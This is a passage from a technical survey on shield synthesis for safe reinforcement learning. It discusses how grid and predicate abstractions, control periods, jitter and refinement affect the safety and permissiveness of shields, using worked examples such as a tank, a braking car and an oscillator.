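A short period can make the abstraction less precise, because it rounds to whole cells more often. If the small tank starts in [4, 5) and fills for one second, its level stays below 6.3. But if the model divides this second into ten periods, it can add another cell in each, so it includes levels up to 15. This does little harm in the tank example, because the agent can start draining whenever the level gets too high.

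A short control period can make shield synthesis fail for a system with momentum if the grid is too coarse. Suppose braking slows a car by 4 to 6 metres per second squared, and the grid has speed cells 1 metre per second wide. With τ = 0.1 seconds, the speed falls by only 0.4 to 0.6 metres per second per period, so a car in the cell [10, 11) may still be in that cell at the next decision. The opponent in the safety game can choose this successor every time. In the abstraction, the car can therefore brake forever without leaving its speed cell, and the shield treats a crash into any wall ahead as unavoidable.

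This loop does not occur in the model if braking always changes the speed by at least one cell width per period. Here that requires 4τ ≥ 1, or a period of at least 0.25 seconds. With speed cells 0.2 metres per second wide, 0.05 seconds is enough, but the grid has five times as many cells. Hsu and colleagues lengthen the period along with the cell width to reduce the uncertainty from cells that lead back to themselves.

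The hardware or the task may also limit how often the controller can act. Kaynama and colleagues mention clinical trials of diabetes control in which insulin could be given only every 30 minutes.

The control period is separate from the time step of the program that solves the differential equation. Reducing the solver's step makes the successor sets and tubes more accurate without giving the agent more decisions or making the abstraction round to whole cells more often. A modeller who wants a more accurate trajectory should shorten the solver's step, because shortening the control period changes the game and may make the shield stricter.

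### Whether brief violations matter

Researchers who work on control barrier functions disagree about whether all this is necessary when the controller acts very often. These functions assign each state a number that is at least zero on the safe set, and the controller limits how fast that number may fall as the system approaches the set's boundary.

In *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022) require safety only at decision times. They argue that conditions for ensuring safety between decisions depend on quantities that are hard to estimate, and that overestimating these can make a controller very conservative. Acting more often reduces this conservatism, but the rate needed may be impractical and may excite vibrations or other effects that the model omits. They also say that when decisions are frequent, violations between them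 can be inconsequential and perhaps undetectable.

They aim for what they call practical safety, which means that for any distance R, however small, any sufficiently short control period must keep the state within R of the safe set at decision times. This allows small violations even at decision times, because their controller uses an approximate model of the motion.

Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023) reply in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* that violations may be catastrophic "no matter how small". Ames is an author of both papers. Bahati and colleagues simulated one car following another, starting on the boundary of the safe set. An ordinary barrier-function controller violated safety at every decision rate they show.

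Their solution adds a term to the controller that pushes the system away from the boundary. They prove that the original safe set then holds at all times if the control period is short enough. But the proof assumes that the controller can influence the barrier function everywhere on the boundary, and the bound on the period contains constants that they admit are difficult to find. In a second simulation, even the adjusted controller violated safety when it acted too slowly.

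Much of this dispute disappears for grid-based shields. If a shield guarantees safety at decision times, the system can go at most Mτ/2 outside the safe set in between, where M is its maximum speed and τ is the time between decisions. At 30 metres per second and 1,000 decisions per second, this is 15 millimetres. That may be less than the error of a position sensor, but it is enough for a robot arm to touch a live wire. A 15-millimetre margin would prevent the violation and usually restricts the system very little. At five decisions per second, the margin grows to 3 metres and restricts the system much more, but a violation of that size would clearly matter.

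The objection about unknown quantities is also weaker here, because a modeller who computes sound successor sets from equations already needs bounds on the system's motion, and these usually give a speed bound too. The objection is stronger for shields built from simulations alone, where such bounds may be missing.

### Jitter, delay and irregular decisions

The proofs so far assume that decisions come exactly τ apart. On a real computer the interval varies, which engineers call jitter. If the next decision can come at any time from τ₁ to τ₂ after the current one, the successor set must contain every state the system can be in at any of those times. The half margin must use the longest period, so it becomes Mτ₂/2.

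Checking the tube isn't enough, because a safe path may pass through losing cells. If the next decision comes early, the system may be in a cell where the shield allows no action.

For the small tank, letting the period vary between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds doesn't change the shield. Filling from [4, 5) leads to levels between 4.63 and 6.43, which fall in the same three cells as before. If missed decisions let the period vary from 1 to 2 seconds, all six cells are still winning, but the agent has only one allowed action in each.

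A delay between measurement and action needs a different correction, because the system keeps moving under the previous action. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins* uses the margin Γ₁ to cover this movement. Suppose the measurement is at most Δ old and wrong by at most ε. The modeller enlarges each cell by ε and computes every state the system can reach from there within time Δ under any action. These states must all lie inside the original cell enlarged by Γ₁, and the margin Γ₂ must be at least ε.

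With a delay of up to 0.1 seconds and an exact sensor, a car at 30 metres per second needs a margin of about 3 metres, while a car at 5 metres per second needs only half a metre. Earlier versions used fixed margins, often chosen for the worst case. The 2015 version lets the margins Γ₁ and Γ₂ vary with the state, so slower cars can have smaller margins.

Some controllers vary the time between decisions on purpose. Hsu and colleagues combine several grids, each with cells and periods twice as large as those of the next finer grid. The controller uses the coarsest grid on which it has a safe action and holds the action for that grid's period. Each grid has its own feedback refinement relation to the concrete system, so safety at decision times holds for any mixture of periods. But coarser grids leave longer gaps between checks. If the shortest of three periods is 0.2 seconds, the longest is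 0.8, and a car at 30 metres per second covers 24 metres in that time. The half margin is then 12 metres on the coarsest grid, compared with 3 on the finest.

Bahati and colleagues instead use an event-triggered controller, which holds its input until the barrier condition is about to fail, then measures the state and computes a new input. They prove that a minimum time passes between updates, so the controller cannot make infinitely many updates in a finite time. Event triggering avoids calculating a safe fixed period in advance, but it requires monitoring the barrier condition continuously.

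An abstraction can also over-approximate the motion between the regions of a partition without discretizing time, so that its guarantee applies to the continuous trajectory. *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control* describes earlier work that does this.

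## Abstraction by predicates instead of grids

In a coarse grid abstraction, a braking car can stay in the same speed cell forever, so the shield treats a crash as unavoidable. The grid lines are placed without regard to whether the car can stop before the wall. Predicate abstraction builds cells from yes-or-no conditions like this one, called predicates. Two states share a cell if every chosen predicate has the same truth value in both. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ cells, however many states the concrete system has.

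Graf and Saidi introduced the method in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* in 1997 to check programs and communication protocols. They start from the initial cell and use a theorem prover to find its successors. For each predicate, the prover tries to show that the predicate always holds after a step from the cell, or that it always fails. If neither proof succeeds, the abstraction includes both outcomes. Both may be possible, or the prover may be too weak to rule one out. A weak prover therefore makes the abstraction less precise but never unsound.

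Today an SMT solver usually does this job. It looks for values that satisfy a formula containing arithmetic, or proves that none exist. Graf notes that SMT solvers did not exist when she and Saidi proposed the method. To test for a transition from cell C to cell C′ under action a, the modeller asks the solver for a state x in C and a successor x′ in F(x, a) that lies in C′. The modeller leaves the transition out only if the solver proves that no such pair exists.

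Ten predicates can give 1,024 cells, and testing every pair of cells takes about a million queries per action. Testing one predicate at a time, as Graf and Saidi do, takes at most 20 proofs per cell and action, or about 20,000 per action. But this method loses relationships between predicates. If a step always makes exactly one of two predicates true, but not always the same one, the prover can't prove either one true or false, so the abstraction also includes successors in which both hold or neither does.

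### A car that has to stop

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and moves towards it at v metres per second. Once a second, the agent chooses to brake or to hold the speed. Braking slows the car by β metres per second squared until it stops, where the environment picks β between 4 and 6 each second. Two predicates are enough to find out where the car is safe:

p: d ≥ 0 (the car has not hit the wall)

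q: v² ≤ 8d (the weakest braking can still stop the car in time)

Since q implies p, there are three cells instead of four. In the first, the car can still stop; in the second, it is going too fast to stop; and in the third, it has crashed.

Can a car that satisfies q brake and then violate q? If the car is still moving after a second of braking, it has travelled v − β/2 metres and its speed is v − β. The query asks for numbers with

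v² ≤ 8d, 4 ≤ β ≤ 6, v ≥ β and (v − β)² > 8(d − v + β/2)

There are none, because

(v − β)² − 8(d − v + β/2) = (v² − 8d) − (β − 4)(2v − β)

On the right, the first bracket is never positive and the product is never negative, so the difference can't be positive. Another query covers cars that stop before the second is up. Stopping takes them v²/(2β) metres, which is at most v²/8 and therefore at most d. So braking preserves q, and every state that satisfies q is winning. The same algebra works for any control period, so the car can't get stuck in a losing loop as it did on the grid.

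Holding the speed is less predictable. At 4 metres per second, a car 20 metres from the wall can still stop a second later. From 5 metres away it ends up too fast, and from 3 metres away it hits the wall. Since all these cars start in the same cell, the shield forbids holding the speed there, even a kilometre from the wall. A third predicate solves this:

r: v² ≤ 8(d − v)

This is q with d replaced by the distance remaining after another second at the same speed. It splits the first cell into "free", where r holds, and "must brake", where it doesn't.

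| Cell | True predicates | Braking leads to | Holding the speed leads to | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | p, q, r | free | free, must brake | both |
| Must brake | p, q | free, must brake | too fast, crashed | brake |
| Too fast | p | any cell | too fast, crashed | none |
| Crashed | none | crashed | crashed | none |

Even with only four cells, this is the most permissive shield, because a car that violates q will crash if its brakes keep working at their weakest. It is also safe between decisions, because the car only moves towards the wall and ends each period either short of it or just touching it.

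### When predicates are better than a grid

Predicates suit the car because the boundary of its winning region is a curve, which a grid can only approximate with steps. A close approximation needs many small cells. Predicates also help with numbers with no upper limit. Graf and Saidi checked a Philips protocol that sends packets of any length and stops after a maximum number of retransmissions, which can be any positive number. They used 19 predicates taken from the conditions in the protocol. These allow more than half a million combinations, but the abstraction needed only 475 states and 685 transitions. Building it took five hours on a workstation of the time. The proofs then ran without the powerful auxiliary facts that people had to supply for earlier proofs of the same protocol.

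Someone still has to choose the predicates. Graf and Saidi recommend conditions that appear in the program and in the property to be proved. For the car, the property supplies only p, which contains no information about stopping. We got q from knowing how brakes work. The solver also needs a formula for the motion that is simple enough for it to handle. A grid is often the better choice when the modeller has a simulator or a complicated differential equation and doesn't know what the winning region looks like.

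### Winning, losing and unknown cells

If the agent can't win the abstract game from a cell, the cell may be losing, or the abstraction may be too coarse to tell. *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, by de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan (2004), separates these cases with two kinds of transition. The opponent can use a may-transition from cell C to cell C′, which exists if at least one state in C can move into C′, while the agent needs a must-transition, which requires that every state in C can move into C′.

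Must-transitions need sets of cells as targets. In an example from the paper, a program copies the number z into x, and the predicates are "x is odd", "y is positive" and "z is negative". From a cell where all three hold, x may become odd or even, so no single cell is guaranteed. But y and z don't change, so the program must end up in one of the two cells where y is positive and z is negative. Similarly, holding the car's speed in the "free" cell leads to either "free" or "must brake", but which one is uncertain. Both are winning, so the shield can allow this action. If must-transitions could lead only to single cells, the shield would have to forbid it.

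The modeller classifies the cells by solving the game twice. The first time, the modeller weakens the agent and strengthens the opponent, so any cell where the agent still wins is certainly winning. The second time, the modeller reverses the roles, so any cell where the agent still loses is certainly losing. All other cells are unknown. Godefroid's *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking* explains that three-valued models can both prove and disprove a property with the same amount of computation as conservative abstractions, which can prove only properties that concern all possible behaviour.

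In the car example with only p and q, the cell where the car can stop is winning and the crashed cell is losing. The "too fast" cell is unknown, although every state in it is losing. Some cars in this cell don't crash within the next second, and the abstraction doesn't record that they are running out of road, so a strengthened agent can stay in the cell forever.

For safety, a shield has to treat unknown cells as losing. The distinction still matters to the modeller, because only unknown cells might yield winning states when split.

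De Alfaro and colleagues also prove that if the agent can stay safe from some state of a game, even a game with infinitely many states, then this can be proved with some finite abstraction. However, their proof groups states by which parts of the property hold in them, and one of these parts is that the agent can stay safe forever. The winning region itself therefore becomes a predicate, as q did for the car, and the theorem doesn't help a modeller find it.

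### Finding predicates from failed games

A program can look for missing predicates by analyzing why the agent loses the abstract game. The counterexample is a strategy for the opponent that answers everything the agent might do, whereas in program checking it is a single run that leads to an error. *Counterexample-guided Control* (Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, 2003) showed how to refine an abstraction using these opponent strategies.

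The opponent's winning strategy forms a tree with a branch for every action available at each of the agent's turns. Every path ends in an error or a dead end. *Summary*, a seminar paper on the method by Dahrendorf (2008), describes how to test whether the strategy is real. The test works from the leaves back to the root, keeping at each node only the concrete states from which the opponent can carry out the rest of the strategy. If any initial state remains at the root, the strategy is real and the agent can lose from that state. If none does, the strategy is spurious, and the program splits the cells along the sets it has just computed and solves the game again.

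Suppose the car starts 100 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and the only predicate is p. In the abstract game, the opponent wins at once, because braking and holding the speed can each lead from "not crashed" to "crashed". But this strategy works only if both actions can lead to a crash from the same concrete state. For a car moving at 4 metres per second or more, that requires d < v − 2, since even the weakest braking shortens the next second's travel by 2 metres. The strategy is spurious because the car, if it brakes, travels at most 18 metres in the next second, and the wall is 100 metres away. The program separates the states with d < v − 2 from the rest, and also separates those in which only holding the speed leads to a crash.

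De Alfaro and Roy proposed a variant in 2007 that needs no tree. For safety games, it picks an unknown cell next to the losing ones and splits off the states from which the opponent can force the game into a losing cell (Neis, *Solving Games Via Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, 2008). To prove a property, this variant never needs a finer abstraction than the method of Henzinger and colleagues. Their method may refine more because it doesn't use sets of cells as targets for must-transitions.

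For the car, each round of the variant extends the lookahead by one second. After k rounds, the boundary is correct for speeds up to 4k metres per second, because even the weakest braking stops such a car within k seconds. If the model limits the speed to 20 metres per second, the search ends after five rounds with the exact winning region. Without a limit, it never ends, because some cars always need longer to stop than the lookahead covers. Stopping the search early is sound but useless here, because the best cell always contains some of these faster cars and so never counts as winning. A modeller who supplies q gets the answer at once.

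Both methods always finish on games with finitely many states. On infinite games, they finish if some finite set of cells can express every set that the computation produces. Neis gives the example of timed games, whose continuous variables are clocks. No refinement method can finish with an answer for every hybrid system, because that would decide undecidable questions. Chatterjee and colleagues use counterexamples in the same way for games that also involve chance.

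### Safety rules with arithmetic

A different approach starts from the safety rule and finds every case that matters before solving the game. The rule is a formula in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "at the next step". Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023), in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*, allow comparisons between numbers in these formulas. At each step the environment picks a number x and the agent answers with a number y. In one of their examples, the agent must follow two rules:

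- If x is below 2, the next y must be greater than 1.
- If x is at least 2, y must be less than x.

The agent can't win if the variables are whole numbers, because the environment can pick 0 and then 2, and the agent would then need a whole number strictly between 1 and 2. If the variables are real numbers, the agent can always answer 1.5.

To decide such games, Rodríguez and Sánchez replace each comparison with a true-or-false variable and add a formula that lists, for each kind of input, which combinations of truth values the agent can bring about. Without this formula, the agent in the whole-number game could claim that y is both greater than 1 and less than 2, although no whole number is. The agent can win the true-or-false game exactly when it can win the original one, so there are no unknown cases. The method always finishes if the solver can decide formulas of the form "there are values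 such that, for all other values, ...". It can do this for linear arithmetic on whole numbers and for polynomials on real numbers.

Finding the kinds of input takes a lot of computation. With n comparisons there are 2ⁿ combinations, and a kind of input can leave the agent any subset of them, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ candidates. That is 256 for three comparisons, 65,536 for four and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for six. In one series of tests, checking every candidate took 3.4 seconds with three comparisons and 47 minutes with four. A faster algorithm uses the result of each query to rule out many other candidates. It handled six comparisons with fewer than 15,000 queries in under seven minutes, and its largest case, with twelve, took almost two hours. Solving the resulting games never took more than seven seconds, so nearly all the effort goes into building the abstraction.

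The method avoids the endless refinement of the car example by not allowing comparisons in its rules to relate values from different steps. The rules therefore can't express the car's motion, where the next distance is the current distance minus the distance travelled.

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir et al., 2024) turns these abstractions into shields. In its example, the environment picks x and the agent responds with y. On the step after any x below 10, y must be greater than 9, and whenever x is at least 10, y must be at most x. If the environment picks 5 and then 10, the only safe integer response to the 10 is y = 10. If the agent proposes 11, the shield replaces it with 10.

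This approach produces two kinds of shield. One follows a single winning strategy of the true-or-false game and accepts any number that matches the truth values the strategy chose. The other computes the whole winning region and accepts every answer that stays in it, which takes longer but blocks fewer proposals. Either shield can choose the safe number closest to the agent's proposal.

Shortcuts in the abstraction also make the shield stricter. Suppose x is 0 and nothing constrains y at this step. Then y = 2 is safe. It is greater than x and at most 9, and an integer y can meet both conditions only if x is 8 or less. An opponent who plays well would pick x = 9 to leave the agent fewer options, so a faster abstraction can drop the case where x is 8 or less without changing who wins. But real environments don't always pick the worst input. A shield built on the faster abstraction is still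 safe, but it treats x = 0 as if it were 9, so it blocks the harmless answer y = 2 and may replace it with −1.

### Robots with continuous actions

In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) apply this work to robots with continuous states and actions. Before deployment, a program checks that the safety rules always leave at least one action, whatever the robot observes and whatever the shield's memory contains. They call a shield that passes this check a "proper shield". During use, a solver replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, if possible the one closest to the original.

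Keeping the check decidable requires removing rules that compare values from different steps. Suppose a robot at position x moves by a, so that its next position is x + a. One rule for each of finitely many regions replaces this equation. Under each rule, if x + a lies in the region, the next position must lie there too. This is enough if the safety rules mention only regions. It also brings back a kind of cell, because the next position can now be anywhere in the region.

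In the main test, a robot crosses an unknown area using 23 distance readings from a laser scanner. One set of rules prevents collisions in the next step. That is enough in this model because the robot has no momentum and can stay where it is, whereas the car would need the stopping-distance rule. Another set forbids repeating a recent action in the same place, so that the robot doesn't move back and forth forever. To compare actions, the shield divides them into a grid.

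These rules can conflict. With a memory of 100 steps and a very coarse action grid, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. This never happened in 500 episodes with the finest grid tested, but the check showed that it still could, which testing alone would have missed.

A fully trained agent collided in 3 per cent of runs without a shield and in none when a shield that had passed the check enforced the collision rules. Its success rate stayed at 87 per cent with these rules, rose to 90 with the rules against repetition, and reached 92 when the shield also chose the closest safe action. When Kim and colleagues removed the agent's distance readings, it collided in 78 per cent of runs. The collision rules reduced this to zero, and the full shield raised the success rate from 22 to 69 per cent. About 1 per cent of runs with the full shield still ended in a collision,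 because the scanner measures only in certain directions and can miss part of an obstacle. The proof covers only what the sensors measure, so the remedy is to add more sensors.

In a second test, four agents had to cross a map without coming too close to each other. The shield reduced the share of runs with violations from 35–49 per cent to zero and raised the success rate from 53–66 per cent to at least 93 per cent. The agents had not been trained to keep their distance, which partly explains the large gain.

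The check can be too strict, because it requires a safe action even in states that a shielded robot can never reach. The solver is also not guaranteed to find a replacement action in time. Kim and colleagues add that it is hard to write rules that are both sensible and possible to satisfy. When a set of rules fails the check, the designer must find which of them conflict, a problem that *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) addresses.

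## How coarse abstractions forbid safe actions

The braking car's four cells gave the most permissive shield, but a sound abstraction may also forbid safe actions. A grid can do this in several ways.

One cause, already seen in the small tank, is that every state in a cell gets the same set of allowed actions. More precise successor sets can't restore the safe actions lost this way, because the tank's successor sets are already exact.

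The abstraction also rounds successor sets up to whole cells. Suppose the tank's cells are [2, 6) and [6, 10). Filling from anywhere in [2, 6) takes the level to between 2.7 and 7.3, which is always safe. But this range overlaps [6, 10), which counts as unsafe because it extends past 8, so the shield must forbid filling in [2, 6). It must also forbid draining there, since a tank at 2 could drop to 0.7. That leaves no winning cell. Marking [6, 10) unsafe had already excluded the levels from 6 to 8, a third of the safe range, before the game was solved.

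These errors build up. Whenever the play enters a cell, the opponent may continue from any state in it, including states that the system could not have reached. After a few periods, this can produce a chain of transitions that no trajectory follows. Brorholt and colleagues saw this effect on the cart-pole with a grid of 20 × 20 cells. After three rounds of the iteration, the shield's boundaries looked roughly like those from a 30 × 30 grid, but when the iteration ran to the end, every cell was losing.

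### The tank at several widths

The next table shows the small tank solved again with different cell widths, always with a cell edge at 2. The last column gives the limit to which filling can raise the level in a tank that starts at 5.

| Cell width | Filling allowed | Draining allowed | Both allowed | Level stays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cells (exact) | [2, 6.7) | [3.3, 8) | [3.3, 6.7) | 8 |
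| 0.5 | [2, 6.5) | [3.5, 8) | [3.5, 6.5) | 7.8 |
| 1 | [2, 6) | [4, 8) | [4, 6) | 7.3 |
| 2 | [2, 6) | [4, 8) | [4, 6) | 7.3 |
| 3 | [2, 5) | [5, 8) | nowhere | 6.3 |
| 6 | nowhere | nowhere | nowhere | no shield |

One period changes the level by at most 1.3, so filling is safe below 6.7 and draining is safe at or above 3.3. The shield can allow filling only in cells that end at or below 6.7, and draining only in cells that start at or above 3.3. The agent can therefore choose either action only when the level is between the first grid line at or above 3.3 and the last one at or below 6.7.

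With cells of width 0.5, those lines are at 3.5 and 6.5. With widths 1 and 2, they are at 4 and 6, so both grids give the same result. With width 3, the only line in this range is at 5, so the agent must fill below it and drain above it. With width 6, there is no line in the range. The single cell [2, 8) contains levels where the agent must fill and others where it must drain, so no action is safe throughout the cell and the winning region is empty.

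### An oscillator that loses every cell

In the tank, the agent can always steer away from the edge of the safe set. Brorholt and colleagues show what can happen without any control, using the frictionless oscillator, whose states circle the origin. They place a disc-shaped obstacle at the centre of a square that runs from −2 to 2 in both directions, and divide the square into 16 cells of width 1. The control period is 1.2, and the agent has a single action that does nothing. In one period, the state (x, y) moves to about

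(0.36x + 0.93y, −0.93x + 0.36y)

This is a clockwise turn of 1.2 radians, or about 69 degrees. Every state keeps its distance from the origin, so a state outside the obstacle never enters it. Yet the game on the grid has no winning cell:

1. The four central cells overlap the obstacle, so they are unsafe from the start.
2. Each of the eight cells next to them contains a state that moves into a central cell. For example, (1, 0) moves to (0.36, −0.93). The first round removes all eight.
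3. Each corner cell contains a state that moves into one of those eight. For example, (1, 1) moves to (1.29, −0.57). The second round removes the corners.

No trajectory follows the chain that removes the corners. A trajectory from (1, 1) stays 1.41 from the origin. To reach the centre, the opponent has to replace (1.29, −0.57) with a state in the same cell that is closer to the origin, such as (1, −0.1).

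Brorholt and colleagues require safety only at decision times, and remark that finer grids could therefore still give a shield. With this control period, however, no finite set of boxes inside the square can be winning. If one were, the rotation would have to keep every state in these boxes inside them. The points of the boxes, edges included, that are furthest from the origin are all corners, so there are only finitely many. The rotation preserves distances, so it must carry each of these corners to another one. But 1.2 radians is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so a corner that keeps turning by that angle never returns to an earlier position, and the boxes would need infinitely many corners.

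*Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* reports a similar failure for rotations. Its algorithm returns the empty set even after splitting boxes wherever that might help.

Giving the agent some control helps, but its actions must move it far enough relative to the size of a cell. In a second example by Brorholt and colleagues, a satellite on the same circular paths can increase or decrease its distance from the centre by 1 per cent per period. On a grid of 176,400 cells, the shield still marks a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe, although continuing ahead or moving outwards is safe there. If this grid has 420 cells along each side of the same square, each cell is about 0.0095 wide. At a distance of 0.5 from the centre, moving outwards increases the distance by only 0.005 per period, which rounding to whole cells can cancel.

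### Why splitting cells helps, and when it doesn't

Splitting cells never shrinks the winning region if the program computes transitions exactly. To prove this, take a coarse grid and a fine grid whose cells each lie inside a single coarse cell. Let V be the set of fine cells inside winning coarse cells.

Every fine cell D in V is safe, because the coarse cell C that contains it is safe. Let a be any action that the coarse shield allows in C. If D leads to a fine cell D′ under a, then some state x in D can reach some state y in D′ under a. Since x is also in C, C leads under a to the coarse cell C′ that contains y. The coarse shield allows a, so C′ is winning. Since D′ also contains y, D′ lies inside C′, so D′ is in V.

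Every cell in V therefore has an action that leads only to cells in V, and the iteration on the fine grid never removes a cell in V. The proof also shows that the fine shield allows every action the coarse shield allows.

The argument requires nested grids, because otherwise D′ may extend beyond C′ into a losing cell. In the tank, reducing the cell width from 3 to 2.5 gives the cells [2, 4.5), [4.5, 7) and [7, 9.5). The last one straddles the limit at 8, so the winning region shrinks from [2, 8) to [2, 7). Permissions can shrink even if the winning region doesn't. With cells of width 1.5, the agent has a free choice on [3.5, 6.5), but with cells of width 1, it has a free choice only on [4, 6). Halving the width of every cell avoids the problem, because the old grid lines remain.

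The proof can also fail when numerical bounds are loose, because it assumes that a fine cell leads only to places its coarse cell could reach. Suppose a program correctly bounds the result of filling from [4, 6) by [4.7, 7.3). For the smaller cell [5, 6), it takes longer time steps and gets the looser range [5.6, 8.1). Both bounds are sound, but the second overlaps an unsafe cell, so the shield now forbids filling in [5, 6). The program can prevent this by intersecting each new range with the range for the original cell.

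### When a fine enough grid must work

Whether refinement eventually finds a shield depends on how much room for error the problem leaves. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* calls this the robust invariance margin. A set has margin r if every state in it has an action that takes the system to a point inside the set and at least r from its boundary.

Suppose a set has a positive margin r, and one period increases the distance between two states by at most a factor L. If the cells are small enough that every state lies less than r/L from the centre of its cell, then an action that takes the centre at least r inside the set also keeps the cell's other states in the set, because they land less than r from where the centre lands. So a controller that looks up only the current cell can keep the system in the set.

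In the tank, some action always brings the level to a point in [2, 8) at least 0.7 from either end, even with the worst disturbance. Since L is 1, any cell width below 1.4 that divides the safe range evenly is therefore small enough. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the table shows a shield at width 3.

Liu (2018), in *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis*, proves a more general result for systems in discrete time, which also covers tasks such as reaching a goal. Let δ₁ be the size of the disturbance the controller must withstand, and let δ₂ be any larger number. Liu's procedure either finds a controller for disturbances up to δ₁ or shows that none exists for disturbances up to δ₂ (with a similar small margin for the safe set). The grid has to satisfy

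δ₁ + L(η + μ) + η + ε ≤ δ₂

where η is the cell width, μ is the spacing between the actions the abstraction considers, and ε is the error in the successor sets. The theorem needs no incremental stability. Meng and Liu (2023), in *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems*, extend this kind of result to random systems.

A shield should also leave the agent as many safe actions as possible, and a similar argument covers this. Imagine a harder version of the system, with disturbances up to δ₁ + Lη and a safe set smaller by η on every side. If the most permissive shield for this version allows an action at even one state of a cell, the grid's shield allows it in the whole cell, provided the successor sets are exact. To see why, take every cell that contains a winning state x of the harder version:

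- The whole cell is safe, because all its states lie within η of x.
- If the agent takes an action allowed at x, any state in the cell lands somewhere that x could also land in the harder version. Every successor cell therefore contains a winning state too.

The iteration never removes these cells. As η shrinks, the harder version approaches the original system. For the tank with cells 0.1 wide, this guarantees a free choice on at least [3.5, 6.5), compared with [3.3, 6.7) in the exact solution.

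Without a margin, refinement may never succeed. It fails for the oscillator and for the system that doubles a number at every step. The second system's winning region is the single point 0, and no cell fits inside a point, so every grid excludes it. Some systems don't need a margin, though. If a system never moves, every half-open cell leads only to itself, and any grid works.

The edge of the winning region is a problem even in systems with a margin elsewhere. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* proves that the winning region has no margin if it is smaller than the safe set. Its algorithm can still approach the region from inside. In one nonlinear example, the region it found covered 94.9 per cent of the area of an outer bound when the algorithm stopped splitting boxes at a size of 0.03, and 97.9 per cent at 0.004.

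The theorems also assume that the successor sets become exact as the cells shrink. The same paper compared its algorithm with a grid abstraction on an inverted pendulum. With cells 0.001 wide, the grid's winning set covered only 2.8 per cent of the region in which the pendulum had to stay, while the algorithm's covered 99.2 per cent with a smallest box size of 0.001. For a second region, the grid's winning set was empty even with cells 0.0005 wide. The grid did poorly because of a loose growth bound, according to the paper. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* attributes some of its own method's conservatism to a similar cause, a single Lipschitz constant for the whole state space, and suggests local estimates instead.

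A fine enough grid may also require a lot of computation. Liu planned a path for a vehicle on a grid with 12,880 states and about 3 million transitions, which took 16 seconds in all. To withstand a disturbance of 0.05, Liu used cells a quarter as wide. The finer grid had 782,691 states and 1.7 billion transitions, and the whole process took 77 minutes.

### What an over-cautious shield does to learning

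An over-cautious shield can make a goal unreachable. Suppose the tank starts at level 5 and the agent earns a reward whenever the level reaches 7.5. The agent can reach 7.5 with cells of width 0.5, but with cells of width 1 the level always stays below 7.3, so the agent never receives the reward, however long it trains. During training, this looks the same as a task with no reward. Measuring safety alone would not reveal this problem. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* therefore reports both how many runs stay safe and how many training attempts reach the goal for a car that has to climb a hill.

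Even when the goal stays reachable, the agent may collect less reward. In the satellite example, where the agent collects rewards by visiting target areas, Brorholt and colleagues report a score of 1.123 without a shield and 0.786 with the grid-based one. Another shield for the same safety rule reached 1.499, so avoiding collisions doesn't alone explain the drop. Shields don't always reduce performance. For the bouncing ball, the agent needed 37.6 hits with the grid-based shield and 39.9 without one.

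In the worst case, the start state is losing and there is no shield to train with. This happened several times when Brorholt and colleagues tested shields built from simulations:

| System | Cells when the start state was losing | Cells when a shield existed |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 190,000 | 1.5 million |
| Oil pump | 280,000 | 1.1 million |
| Voltage converter | 310,000 | 1.7 million |

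On the coarser grid for the converter, sampling two points per dimension gave a shield, but with three or four points the start state was classified as unsafe. Since every sampled transition is real, a sound abstraction on any of these coarser grids would also classify the start state as unsafe. Overly loose successor sets can also make the start state unsafe in the abstraction. For the bouncing ball, this happened with JuliaReach at a time step of 0.002 seconds, after a run of more than 24 hours. A step of 0.001 seconds on the same grid gave a shield.

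The modeller then needs to know whether the system or the grid makes the start state losing. Solving the game twice, as described for predicates, can show which, and *An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis* (2015) applies the same idea to successively finer partitions. Running the agent from a losing start state anyway gives up the guarantee. In the library by Pranger and Könighofer, a shield with a limit on risk falls back to the least unsafe actions when no action meets the limit.

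### The 2019 objection

Zhu and colleagues argued in 2019 that finite abstractions of continuous systems are typically either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse. They added that the user has to supply the abstraction, and that automatic tools often take hours even for simple systems with four variables.

This was already too pessimistic for systems with two or three variables. Four years earlier, Reissig and colleagues had built and solved their aircraft model in under 12 minutes. Later work also weakened the complaint about manual effort. Brorholt and colleagues computed a shield for the voltage converter on 7 million cells in 16 to 79 minutes, depending on the number of samples, and Coshy now automates the process. But these shields rely on sampling and have no proof of safety. Computing the sound version for the bouncing ball, which has only two continuous variables, took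 41 hours. The user still chooses the variables and the resolution.

The objection remains strong for systems with many variables. One of the test systems of Zhu and colleagues combines a two-variable oscillator with a 16th-order filter, for a total of 18 variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten intervals would give 10¹⁸ cells. Their method instead finds a simple control program and a polynomial condition that the program provably maintains, so it needs no cells. The shield switches to the program whenever the agent would violate the condition.

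This method can also be too restrictive. In the 18-variable system, only 74 per cent of the shield's interventions prevented a decision that was actually unsafe. The degree of the polynomial affects how restrictive the shield is, much as cell width does. For a pendulum, the search found no suitable condition of degree 2 within two hours. The shield intervened 40,542 times with degree 4 and 30,787 times with degree 8, which can describe a larger safe region.

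## Refining, layering and transforming the abstraction

If one region of a uniform grid needs small cells, the whole grid must use them. Often only a few regions need that precision, such as the area around an obstacle. In other systems, the cells have to be small mainly because the grid lines cut across the direction of motion. A modeller can mix cell sizes, change coordinates or split the system into smaller models.

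### Large cells where they suffice

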